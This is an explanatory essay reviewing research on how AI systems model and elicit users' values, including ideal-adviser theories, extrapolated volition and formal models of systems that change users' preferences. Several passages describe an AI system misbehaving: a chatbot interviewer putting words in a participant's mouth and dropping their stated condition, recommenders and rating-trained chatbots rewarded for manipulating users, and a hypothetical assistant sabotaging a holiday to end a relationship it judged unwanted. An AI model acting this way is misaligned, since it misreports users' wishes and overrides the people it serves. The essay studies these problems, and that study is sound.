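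One of their results also supports less than they claim. They showed participants their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. In an appendix, they cite this as evidence that people endorse the wiser value ahead of their own. But someone could think the placement fair, given how everyone voted, and still prefer their own value.

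All three researchers also worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which develops the idea into a broader programme. It calls for "thick" models of value that record the structure and justification of what people care about. Such a model should distinguish a change that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. The paper describes these models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations.

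Other recent methods look for the reasons behind people's choices. In *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025), people make decisions in a role-playing game, and a language model instructed to act as an anthropologist writes a narrative profile of each player's motives. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model asks a user questions about tasks such as kitchen work. It stops when it judges that it has enough information or reaches the message limit, then turns the answers into rules.

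### When the interviewer supplies the answer

The main objection to these methods is that questions shape answers, so a fluent interviewer may record values it supplied itself. Klingefjord and colleagues published the full text of a conversation that shows how this can happen.

The question was how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The participant, who strongly opposed abortion, recalled thinking they were pregnant in college, and said they had been scared and had not fully considered the outcome of their actions. The chatbot summarised this as a habit of reflecting on "the full outcomes of your actions", which is close to the opposite. Later it asked whether consulting the Bible made the participant feel more confident in their decisions and more aligned with their values. The participant said yes to both, in nearly the chatbot's words.

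The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant accepted it only for Christian users, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide its interactions with all users, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the moral graph. When the participant still refused, it asked them to consider only their own conversations with ChatGPT. The participant answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot thanked them for submitting their value, but the card in the transcript does not include the condition, which they had stated three times.

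One transcript cannot show how often this happens. But Klingefjord and colleagues present the conversation as a success, one that revealed a personal value beneath an ideological statement. If the participant later said the card expressed what they cared about, that answer would also have counted as a success in the survey.

The interviews in Blair's first study are harder to interpret. Five participants said the system's guesses and suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. Blair and colleagues take this as a sign that the reflection worked, and they may be right. Someone who had never thought about garbage might be glad the system mentioned it. But if the system had suggested something else, such as whether the agent blocks its neighbours, the same person might have settled on a different definition and been just as satisfied.

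A system needs a rule for interpreting answers, just as it needs a choice model for interpreting choices. Suppose it asks the clip reader, "Would you like to read more long articles?" To use made-up numbers, perhaps 95% of readers who, on reflection, want long articles would say yes, but so would 70% of those who are happy with clips, because yes sounds like the right answer. A yes then multiplies the odds that the reader wants long articles by only about 1.4. If the system instead asks what the reader would like their evenings to look like, perhaps 50% of the first group and 10% of the second would mention reading, so that answer multiplies the odds by 5. A system that treats both answers as equally strong evidence will become too confident, and repeating the leading question will increase its overconfidence.

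Open questions are therefore an obvious remedy, and chatbots can be good at asking them. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (2026) cites earlier work in which chatbot surveys drew more informative open answers than web forms did. The risk is greater when the chatbot improvises a follow-up. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) reviews three studies of AI voice interviewers. None of them reported invented questions or answer choices, but the review found the evidence on the quality of follow-up questions inconclusive.

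Open questions also bring back the original difficulty, since people cannot name a preference they have not formed. *DimSteer* relies on recognition being easier than recall, so the user needs to see some options. A reasonable compromise is to ask openly first and make suggestions afterwards, as Blair's method does, and to keep both answers so that a researcher can see what changed. The suggestions could also conflict, so that the user cannot agree with all of them.

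Another remedy is for users to write their own summary before they see the system's. The abortion opponent's last sentence recorded their view more accurately than the card did. Klingefjord and colleagues would object that people left to themselves usually produce goals, rules or slogans. That is a good reason to keep the interview, but the system could still store the user's summary next to the card and ask about any conflict between them.

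Researchers can also check whether people would accept almost any description of themselves. *AI and My Values* (2026) showed participants pairs of unlabelled charts of their values, and in some pairs one chart was deliberately the opposite of the other. If people cannot tell which chart is theirs, their approval of a single chart means little. But an opposite is easy to spot, so a description that is mostly right but leaves out one important condition could pass this test.

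Repeating the interview later is probably the most useful check, especially with different wording. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks for a second reflection when it detects a later event that may be related to the first conversation. By then, the person may have seen how the advice turned out. A changed answer could reflect experience or a change of mood, so the system would need to ask why it changed.

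A stable answer is better evidence, but a value that the first interviewer suggested may also last, because the person has come to believe it. A second interview by the same language model may repeat the influence of the first. To measure that influence, researchers could give two groups of similar people different suggestions in the first interview, then interview them again a month later. If the groups still differed in the direction of those suggestions, part of what the interviewer recorded would have come from its own suggestions.

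## Modelling what a person would want if better informed

Suppose someone picks up a glass of bleach, thinking it is water. A model built from their choices would correctly predict that they will drink it, and if a system asked which glass they wanted, they would choose the same one. The system might learn from better questions that they are thirsty, but it would still have to combine their thirst with a fact they don't know. On the third view, the user model should do this by representing what the person would want if they knew more and had thought more carefully. The bleach example comes from *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2012), a post that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong.

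The reason to model what a person would want if better informed is that both their choices and their words reflect their mistakes. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible, so the marriage would not benefit her. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting things that would benefit them. Someone who would love pineapple may have no desire for it, so a system that served only existing desires would never suggest it.

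In a passage quoted in *Ideal Decisions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Railton observes that people who want something but wonder whether it is good for them typically feel that they know too little or have not reflected properly. Considerate people also allow for what others don't know. If a friend asks for orange juice and the refrigerator holds only lemonade, you bring the lemonade because you assume they would want it if they knew there was no orange juice.

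### An adviser with full information

Someone who wants to see a film benefits from looking up the session times, even though their fully informed self would already know the times and have no wish to look. This is a counterexample to the simple theory that what is good for a person is what their fully informed self would want.

Railton's 1986 article "Moral Realism", quoted in *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), avoids this by adding a step. A+ is what an actual person, A, would be with unlimited imagination, faultless reasoning about means and ends, and full knowledge of A's psychology, history and circumstances. What is good for A is whatever A+ would want A to want, or to seek, if A+ were in A's actual position. A+ knows the session times but also knows that A does not, and so would want A to look them up. Philosophers call this an *ideal adviser* theory.

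Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed a related idea, *coherent extrapolated volition*, in 2004. He meant it for a very advanced AI that would act for all of humanity by doing what people would agree they wanted "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Extrapolating one person's wishes can be considered separately.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes three ways to extrapolate what people want. The first is to add knowledge, as in the lemonade example. The second is to consider more arguments. Someone who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The third is to add self-knowledge and some self-control. Someone who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and sincerely believes they do it out of kindness, might stop if they saw how bitter they felt towards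 the people who wear them.

In the discussion under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky outlines how a system might compute what a person would want if better informed. It builds an accurate model of how the person decides, then separates the person's ultimate aims from their factual beliefs. It replaces those beliefs with its own more accurate ones and runs the decision again. The thirsty person still wants water, but with the corrected belief that the glass contains bleach, the model rejects it. Yudkowsky warns that an accurate model of human decisions would be very messy, and that extracting coherent wishes from it is not trivial.

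Railton defines a person's good, so his theory must give a plausible answer in every case. crazy88 and the co-author point out that extrapolation only has to help a system estimate what someone values, and an estimate can be useful even with some error. This difference matters because several objections to ideal advisers show that a perfect one might be impossible.

### Lives that nobody could compare

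Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. He claims that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, someone who has spent thirty years in a monastery could not find out what a life in finance would have been like for them if they had never entered the monastery.

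An adviser comparing such lives would apparently have to live one, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that remembering a life from a changed outlook may be very different from living it, so the adviser could still misjudge that life. The process might also drive the adviser insane.

He also objects that a person's outlook changes over time, so there is a different idealised self for each age, and these selves may give conflicting advice. He adds that an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that its ordinary counterpart would be better off dead, much as someone might despair of life after a severe brain injury. Yudkowsky replies that such an adviser is measuring the ordinary life as a loss from its own position, and that a well-built extrapolation would instead assess how the ordinary person would experience each outcome, including their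 joy in modest improvements.

The best general reply to Sobel's argument is that the adviser doesn't need to be perfect. *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post that reconstructs the argument premise by premise, finds that it works only if the adviser is required never to err. No method of judging lives could meet that standard. People choose between careers with only a rough idea of each, and a system that did somewhat better would still be worth consulting.

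Yudkowsky also doubts that living a life always gives the best view of it. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin an excellent idea, but he does not now want a system to treat that as a reason to give him some. He would judge the possible lives by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he might acquire later. This seems right for heroin but is less convincing for parenthood or the monastery, where the new outlook might be an improvement and the person is unsure about their old values. Both kinds of experience change what people want, so a system needs another standard to tell them apart.

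*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* adapts a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to address the problem of conflicting selves. The system simulates several versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and lets them vote and trade. A version that cared greatly about one decision could give way on others to win it. The result depends on which versions are included. If most of the lives open to someone would drive them insane, choosing versions at random could produce "a vote by the mad". One commenter asks why voting should settle conflicts within a person when people do not accept it as a final answer to their conflicts with each other.

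### Advice from a stranger

The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person's better-informed self might have no authority over them, even if it is a competent adviser (summarised in a review by Norlin, 1995). For example, someone who freely points out their friends' faults may lack the empathy needed to grasp how uncomfortable the friends feel. Their better-informed self would have that empathy and so would care about the friends' feelings, but the person may be no more moved by this than someone who hates chocolate is by an imaginary self who is obsessed with it.

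Rosati also doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. Someone who chooses between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of determined insensitivity is choosing what kind of person to be. Fully appreciating either life normally requires already being a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

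Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He also suggests limiting the adviser's knowledge to what the person is capable of knowing. That would keep the adviser recognisable but rule out some useful corrections. Beaulieu (1997) argues that a person's ideals are part of what motivates them. On this view, a tactless person who wishes they were kinder already has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser. This is a good answer for people with such an ideal, but not for someone who is content to be tactless.

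### Two models and a conversation

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, proposes designing personalised AI advisers around people's ideals. The adviser keeps one model of the user as they are and another of their *aspirational self*, the person they wish to be. It builds both from questionnaires, interviews and possibly records of behaviour, and can revise them. When the user asks for advice, it compares the models and gives the answer it predicts is most likely to narrow the gap.

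Unlike Railton's A+, the aspirational self starts from the user's own picture of a better self, which may be vague, romanticised or contradictory. A+ might tell the user to abandon that picture. But the user can at least recognise the aspirational self, which reduces Rosati's worry that an idealised self would be a stranger to them.

Aspirations also change, which creates what Lang calls the *Anchoring Problem*. An adviser could "chase the horizon" by adopting each change in the user's aspirations, but it would then accept any excuse. Or it could "drop anchor" and hold to the user's original values, but it might then keep pushing them towards a self they had outgrown.

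Lang imagines a user, a lapsed vegetarian, who asks an adviser what to do when a host offers a meat dish. The adviser appeals to the user's wish to be a vegetarian, but the user replies that this doesn't describe them. The adviser's models of the user may have been wrong from the start, or the user may have changed. Or the models may be right, and the user may be disowning a value they still hold, because living up to it is hard. Lang suggests that "I never believed that" points to a bad model and "I no longer believe that" to a change of mind, but someone making excuses could say either.

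His solution is *co-reasoning*, in which the adviser and the user exchange reasons before the adviser revises its models. The adviser might ask the vegetarian whether they used to think eating meat was wrong, what they felt when it reminded them, and why this temptation is harder to resist than those they have overcome. The adviser must also explain its doubts. It asks for more justification when a change is sudden, large and poorly explained. The user only has to show that their values have changed, not that the new values are good. If the conversation is inconclusive, the adviser keeps its models unchanged and waits for more evidence.

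This is better than either extreme, but Lang has not tested it on users. In conversation, a fluent user could talk the adviser into accepting an excuse, while the adviser could keep using the old model for someone who had sincerely changed their mind but couldn't explain why. Lang leaves to future work designs for users who have little self-insight or limited capacity for long discussions.

### A lapse or a change of mind

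Suppose a user asks in January for help staying vegetarian and eats no meat for two months. In March they eat meat at six dinners out of ten. The adviser considers two explanations, a lapse and a change of mind, using the evidence below. The probabilities are made up.

| What the adviser learns | Probability if it is a lapse | Probability if they changed their mind | Effect on the odds of a change |
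|---|---|---|---|
| The user eats meat at a given dinner | 0.6 | 0.6 | × 1 |
| The user says, "I'm not a vegetarian any more" | 0.3 | 0.9 | × 3 |
| The user feels guilty afterwards | 0.8 | 0.4 | × 0.5 |
| The user puts meat on next week's shopping list | 0.2 | 0.6 | × 3 |

The dinners don't help distinguish a lapse from a change of mind, and a hundred more at the same rate wouldn't either. If the other three pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds of a change by 4.5. An adviser that started with even odds would now favour a change of mind by 4.5 to 1. One that started at 10 to 1 for a lapse, because it gave great weight to what the user said in January, would still favour a lapse by about 2.2 to 1. Both have updated correctly on the same evidence, so they disagree only because they started with different odds.

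The guilt is hard to interpret. Lang suggests that feeling one has betrayed one's integrity points to a lapse, while feeling estranged from the old value points to a real change. But he also discusses Huckleberry Finn, who felt guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery because he believed that helping him was wrong. Huck was acting on a better view that he did not yet endorse. Someone who gave up vegetarianism after careful thought might likewise feel guilty for months out of habit.

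Lang bases his default on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will. Callard describes a *dominant* perspective, which a person endorses when they deliberate, and a *subordinate* one, which sometimes supplies the reason they act on. The taste of meat counts as a reason only in the vegetarian's subordinate perspective, and the vegetarian cannot weigh the two perspectives on a common scale when deliberating. Lang argues that the adviser should normally support the dominant perspective but stay open to challenge, because a new aspiration may begin as a subordinate perspective.

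### Which part of a divided person

Lang's default assumes that the user's deliberate view has the best claim to be theirs. *The self-unalignment problem*, another forum post, discusses what it means for a system to do what someone wants when parts of that person disagree. It describes a person as a set of parts that have different goals but share an understanding of the world, together with a mechanism that combines their goals into action.

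A system could follow a person's explicit requests. Suppose someone asks for help being more productive at work. Their friends, family, sports and art compete with work for their attention, so the system might make them care less about these things. That would do what they asked at the expense of most of what they value.

A system could also look past the request and work out what the parts of a person's mind would settle on after more thought. Say someone asks for help choosing a holiday with their partner. The system simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that they are staying in the relationship only because they fear living alone. It then books a horrible destination to cause a break-up. The system might be right that the person would leave after enough reflection, but they have not done that reflecting, and they asked for help with a holiday.

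Giving every part of a person more time to think may not settle which part to follow, because some values are harder to work out than others. The vegetarian's liking for meat is easy to evaluate, but concern for animals may depend on difficult questions about what animals feel. The post also discusses a result by Andrew Critch about parties with different beliefs who share a machine. If the machine's policy cannot be improved for one party without harming another, it tends over time to favour the party whose predictions are more accurate. If this applied to the parts of one person, a compassionate part with naive beliefs about farming would lose influence, however good its values were.

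Consulting second-order desires, as Frankfurt's distinction might suggest, may not resolve the conflict, because those desires can conflict too. The vegetarian may want both to stop wanting meat and to stop being so strict with themselves. *The self-unalignment problem* argues that many combinations of preferences and preferences about preferences may be stable, with nothing to select between them. It describes extrapolated volition as a promising direction but far from something an engineer could implement.

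Yudkowsky, quoted in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, answers that the system should act only on the parts of an extrapolation that cohere, and otherwise keep acceptable options open. Arbital gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper can let them choose their own topping and focus on making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Similarly, an adviser could help the vegetarian be a gracious guest whichever dish they choose. This is sensible, but it means the method offers the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most.

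### Why an error can survive the person's objections

The philosopher David Enoch compares idealising someone's desires to servicing a watch. Charging the battery makes sense because the correct time does not depend on the watch. He argues that philosophers who think idealised desires *make* things good for us have no such reason to idealise. Sobel replies that the purpose of idealising is to give people an accurate idea of what each option would be like, just as tasters cleanse their palates between flavours of ice cream.

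That may be enough to defend the theory, but a taster eventually eats the ice cream and can check the prediction. A system that predicts what a user would conclude after twenty more years of reflection can't compare its answer with the real one. Sobel mentions the common complaint that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want. He uses it to answer the charge that philosophers chose the standard to get the answers they liked, since they would surely have picked one that was easier to consult. Not knowing what that person would want is still a serious practical problem for someone building a user model.

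An extrapolation can go wrong even when the underlying model predicts choices well. Suppose the clip reader values a good night's sleep at 10 points, and the system considers two accounts of why they choose clips:

| Clips / articles | The reader is mistaken about sleep | The reader enjoys clips more |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 1 / 2 | 4 / 2 |
| Believed chance of sleeping well | 80% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
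| Total value, as the reader sees it | 9 / 7 | 9 / 7 |
| Total value if the true chances are 50% / 60% | 6 / 8 | 9 / 8 |

Under the noisy-choice formula, both accounts predict that the reader will choose clips on 88% of evenings. But once the system corrects the reader's beliefs, it recommends articles under one account and clips under the other. The accuracy of the system's predictions therefore cannot show which extrapolation is right.

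In this case the system could tell the reader about the sleep and see whether they switch. Small extrapolations are fairly safe because the person can receive the missing fact and respond. Larger ones depend on experiences the person will never have or arguments they could not follow, and asking them to review an inferred profile would mostly test whether it describes them as they are now. Arbital warns that if designers kept trying new definitions until one gave acceptable answers, they would probably settle on the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

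The person might still object, but the view always gives the system a reason to discount objections, because they come from the less informed self. Suppose the vegetarian's adviser assumes that people in a lapse are as likely to disown their values as people whose values have changed. "I'm not a vegetarian any more" then no longer affects the odds. They start at 10 to 1 for a lapse, fall to about 6.7 to 1 given the guilt and the shopping list, and stay there however often the user repeats the statement. If the user gets upset, the adviser may count that as further evidence of inner conflict. Lang also warns that people may accept false claims about themselves from a machine that seems to know them better than they do, and that these beliefs can become self-fulfilling. If the user eventually gives in and becomes a vegetarian again, the adviser's prediction will look correct, even if its own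 insistence produced the result.

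## Treating preferences as partly made by the system

An adviser that persuades a lapsed vegetarian to give up meat again by insisting on it has changed what the user wants. On the fourth view, this kind of influence is normal. If people often form their preferences on the spot, a system that supplies much of what they see helps form those preferences, so its designers need to decide what influence it may have.

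### Two bets and two answers

Some of the best evidence that people construct preferences comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

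The two bets are worth almost the same on average, $3.95 and $3.94. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell each one for. 127 of the students (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

Students rated their preference for the safe bet at about 3 out of 4 whether or not they later reversed it, so indifference does not explain the reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually not far enough. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so the odds matter more. When the researchers asked other students for the most they would *pay* for a bet, reversals were less common.

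The effect also appeared when people played with their own money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, ran a similar game in a Las Vegas casino with 44 people, seven of them professional dealers. Among the favourable bets, players chose the safe one 229 times, and in 185 of those cases (81%) they later priced the long shot higher.

A system that learned from these players' choices would often infer that they preferred the safe bet, while one that learned from their prices would infer the opposite.

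People may still have something stable to discover. In the 1972 report, Lichtenstein and Slovic still refer to a person's "underlying system of values", which a crude way of judging can misrepresent. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also argues that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. In the paper's model, a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other where possible, and then decides. The clip reader might judge an evening's options by how restful they are and how much there is to learn from them. Some people may never have compared rest with learning, and some choices may resist any comparison, such as one between a democratic country where you would be poor and a richer one where you would have no political freedom.

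If the reader has never weighed rest against learning, a user model has no existing trade-off to match. The app still has to put something at the top of the screen, and that choice may affect which standard the reader thinks of first. People also sometimes want a system to influence them. Students and therapy patients, for example, come in order to change. Designers who ignore their influence will still have it, but they won't control its direction. Together, these points make the best case for the fourth view.

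*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites two large studies of such influence. In one, altering the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users changed the emotions they expressed. In the other, people who left Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. After these studies, it is hard to believe that a feed has no effect on its users, although emotions and political attitudes are not quite preferences, and a huge sample can detect a very small effect.

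The view fits some preferences better than others. Kanwal and Tran also review research on how choosing an option can lead people to value it more, which happens mostly when their initial preferences are weak or uncertain. A taste in short videos is probably easier to create than a commitment to vegetarianism.

### Ten evenings with a changing reader

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a system that plans ahead. It consists of the possible states of the world, the system's possible actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a fixed reward function. The system looks for a *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the *horizon*.

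Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the person change as well. Their *Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process* adds θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition rule

T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

gives the probability of the next state of the world, *s*′, and the person's next cognitive state, θ′, when the system takes action *a*. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so present and future versions of one person can score the same evening differently. Designers must then decide which version's scores count. If no single policy is best according to every version the system could bring about, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

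For example, suppose an evening of articles is worth 5 to the clip reader at present, and an evening of clips is worth 3. Two evenings of clips permanently create a reader who values clips at 9 and still values articles at 5. The app plans the next ten evenings:

| Objective | Preferences that score each evening | Clips throughout | Articles throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those the reader starts with | 30 | 50 |
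| Real-time reward | Those the reader holds that evening | 78 | 50 |
| Final reward | Those the reader ends with | 90 | 50 |

Clips score 78 in real time because the first two evenings are worth 3 each and the other eight are worth 9 each. A system that maximises *real-time reward* therefore accepts two low-scoring evenings to make the reader easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained over long horizons to increase engagement do something similar, because each click reflects what the person wants at that moment. They also prove that, in a class of simple cases with a one-way change like this one, real-time reward always favours influencing the person if the changed person can get a higher average reward and the horizon is long enough.

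*Final reward* is appealing because people often judge better in hindsight. But it ignores every objection the person has since dropped, so it gives the system even more reason to change the person's preferences. Training chatbots on ratings that people give after reading an answer resembles this objective and can reward manipulation.

The total of 78 adds one reader's points to another's, and it isn't obvious that a 9 from the second reader represents three times as much good as a 3 from the first. The numbers also don't establish whether the change is bad. If the clips were difficult music that a listener learned to love over two evenings, 78 would look like the right answer. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and later ones at +100, but a different story with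 the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

### Lock-in, and objectives that forbid too much

Under *initial reward*, the app recommends articles to this reader. This objective can still lead the app to influence the reader, even though changing their preferences cannot change the scores. Suppose the app first learns what the reader wants just after they have spent two evenings watching clips elsewhere. It records the initial value of clips as 9 and serves clips every night. If the reader's old taste returned, the app would still use the recorded 9, and two more evenings of clips would restore the new taste.

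Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. When a person's preferences change, a system with lock-in can push the person back toward the old preferences in its model, which goes beyond the failure of a model that is only out of date. Retraining may not help, because a reader who has come to love clips will ask for more of them.

Maximizing initial reward can also lead people to reject the preferences it is based on. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. His assistant can motivate him to become one, but he will then hate being a poet. If policies are scored by his original ambition, the best one is to make him a poet and keep him one, however miserable he becomes.

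Several other objectives compare the system with a baseline in which it does nothing. *Natural shifts reward* scores each evening by the preferences the person would have had without the system. This allows for the ways preferences ordinarily change as people grow up, but it gives a tutor no credit for teaching a pupil to enjoy algebra if the pupil would otherwise have kept hating it. It would also still push Derek into poetry, since his ambition would have lasted if the assistant had done nothing.

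Under *constrained real-time reward*, the system may not change how a user's preferences would have developed without its influence. The app therefore serves the reader articles without turning them into a conspiracy theorist. But the constraint also prevents the tutor from awakening an interest in algebra, or from keeping a pupil interested in school who would otherwise have lost interest.

Another proposal is to shorten the system's horizon. A *myopic* system, which considers only tonight's reward, serves our reader articles because they earn 5 and clips earn 3. The two plans tie at 15 over three evenings and clips win over ten, so a system must look at least four evenings ahead before influencing the reader earns more reward. However, a short horizon favours clickbait, which brings an immediate click but loses the reader's trust later. That was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.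 Myopic systems are also less capable, because they cannot plan a course of lessons.

Under *privileged reward*, the system serves one set of preferences that its designers have decided is correct. Carroll and colleagues count both correcting human biases and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition as examples. The result depends on which preferences the designers pick, and they cannot derive that choice from the mathematics.

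Carroll and colleagues propose *ParetoUD* (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"), which accepts a policy only if every version of the person that the system could bring about rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that cannot be improved for one version without making another worse off.

Suppose that without the app, the reader would find articles worth 4 an evening to either version, for a total of 40. If the app serves clips on *n* evenings and articles on the rest, the two versions score the ten evenings as follows:

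present reader: 50 − 2*n*

changed reader: 50 + 4*n*

Both scores are at least 40 when *n* is at most 5. ParetoUD therefore allows up to five evenings of clips, although two are enough to create the changed reader. If the reader could find articles worth 5 without the app, the baseline would rise to 50 and the rule would forbid even one evening of clips. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. ParetoUD is meant to avoid judgements about good and bad influence, but what it allows depends heavily on what would have happened without the system.

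Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Their examples are deliberately tiny, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The problem arises even though they assume that the system knows everyone's preferences and how they will change. They are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without having solved the problem.

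### Putting limits on change

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function in their model scores what happens to a person but cannot directly score a change in who that person is. The clip reader might enjoy clips at 9 and still resent having acquired the taste. Kanwal and Tran address this with *meta-preferences*, which in their framework are limits on how a system may change someone.

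They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. The reader might want a clip now, plan to finish an article by Friday, think of themselves as well informed, and value learning. The system estimates the person's well-being over the whole period and tries to improve it within five constraints:

- *Inner coherence* limits the total conflict between layers over time.
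- *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person is with the whole period when they look back from its end.
- *Bounded influence* limits how far preferences may move from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- *Epistemic integrity* requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference do not increase, on average.
- *Empowerment under uncertainty* requires the system to keep more of the person's options open when it is less sure what they want.

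The framework also separates what the algorithm does from how the interface presents it, because designers control the interface and should take responsibility for its effects. Kanwal and Tran describe the framework as a sketch. They leave open how to measure conflict or distance, how much of each to allow, and which baseline to use.

### Producing a person who approves

The obvious objection, which concerns reflective endorsement, is that an app can pass Kanwal and Tran's test by changing the person into someone who approves of what it did. The result depends only on whether the final person would have preferred some readily available alternative, even if they were poorly informed or under pressure. After ten evenings of clips, the changed reader values clips at 9 and articles at 5, so they would not have preferred an alternative, and the app passes.

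Some of the other constraints don't help, and inner coherence may even favour the change. Suppose the reader's identity favours articles while their short-term wants favour clips, and each evening of disagreement counts as one unit of conflict. Leaving the reader as they are produces ten units. Bringing their identity into line with their wants after two evenings produces only two, so with a limit of five, the app would have to change the reader in one direction or the other. Kanwal and Tran intend lower layers to adapt to higher ones, but their measure of conflict does not depend on which layer changes.

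Epistemic integrity would stop the app from falsely claiming that its articles are badly researched, but not from showing clips, since a reader can come to like clips without believing anything false. Empowerment might count against a change that left the reader unable to enjoy articles, but it has no formula yet. It also weakens as the system becomes more certain of what someone wants, so it would constrain the app less once the reader had come to love clips and was easy to predict.

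Bounded influence is the constraint that can block the change. It requires

sum over all evenings of *d*(preferences with the system, preferences under the baseline) ≤ *B*

where *d* is a measure of distance and *B* is a budget. If the baseline reader keeps valuing clips at 3, the changed reader is 6 points away on each of the last eight evenings, for a total of 48. Any budget below 48 rules out the plan.

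This constraint has its own problems. Kanwal and Tran add a second limit, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change. As written, it caps the distance from the baseline at any one time, so it would stop a gradual change as well as a sudden one. Their distance also compares average preferences, so a policy equally likely to raise the value of clips by 3 points or lower it by 3 would count as having no influence.

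A budget also takes no account of direction. A tutor who raised the value of articles by 6 points for eight evenings would use up the same 48. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the right baseline might be a human tutor, whose own influence would then be free. But if the baseline is a rival app that already turns people into clip lovers, so is doing the same. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor fit for cases such as addiction, where protecting someone's agency may require changing their preferences. The constraints can stop a system from creating its own supporters, but only if someone has first decided which influences are acceptable. (Lang's Anchoring Problem is a version of the same difficulty.)

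The app could also ask the person before trying to change their taste. The current reader could refuse, while someone who found long articles dull but wished they didn't could accept help. This would give the person a say without treating their preferences as permanent. Asking is less useful when people can't foresee what a change would be like, and how the app asks might influence the answer.

### Standards that fit a role

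A librarian and a tutor may both want to change what someone reads, but we expect different things of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should likewise meet the standards that suit its role, and should use the user's preferences as information about how to do so.

The argument starts from the claim that people construct preferences from values and reasons. If so, a preference is not the most basic fact about what matters to someone, and satisfying it is not obviously the right goal. Adding information solves part of the problem, as people may change their minds because they have learned something. But they also change through drift, by choice, or by adapting to bad circumstances, and then their later preferences need not be better informed than their earlier ones. A system that must choose between the two needs a standard beyond how well informed they are.

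Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that current training already relies on such standards to some extent. People who compare a chatbot's answers during training usually judge which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than report what they personally want.

The standard for a general-purpose assistant would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant does not assume that it knows what the user wants, or that a preference from one part of life applies to another. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the user's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and lets them change through exploration and reflection without manipulating them. It also respects other people.

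The paper also suggests a way to remove one motive for manipulation. An assistant that adds up its rewards over everything the user asks for gains by persuading the user to ask for easier things. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose an agent that can rank its options within a given series of requests but has no preference between one series and another. By extension, an app could prefer a better article to a worse one for today's reader, with no preference about whether that reader becomes a clip lover. They admit it is still unclear how to build such agents at scale.

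Roles can settle some questions that reward functions leave open. A tutor may try to make a pupil enjoy algebra as part of the job, but a restaurant guide should not try to make its users hungrier. However, the condition "without manipulating them" assumes a distinction between good and bad influence that Carroll and colleagues could not find in the mathematics. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected to negotiate and agree on the standards. That agreement gives a reason to accept the result, though a majority could still agree on a standard that suits a particular user badly.

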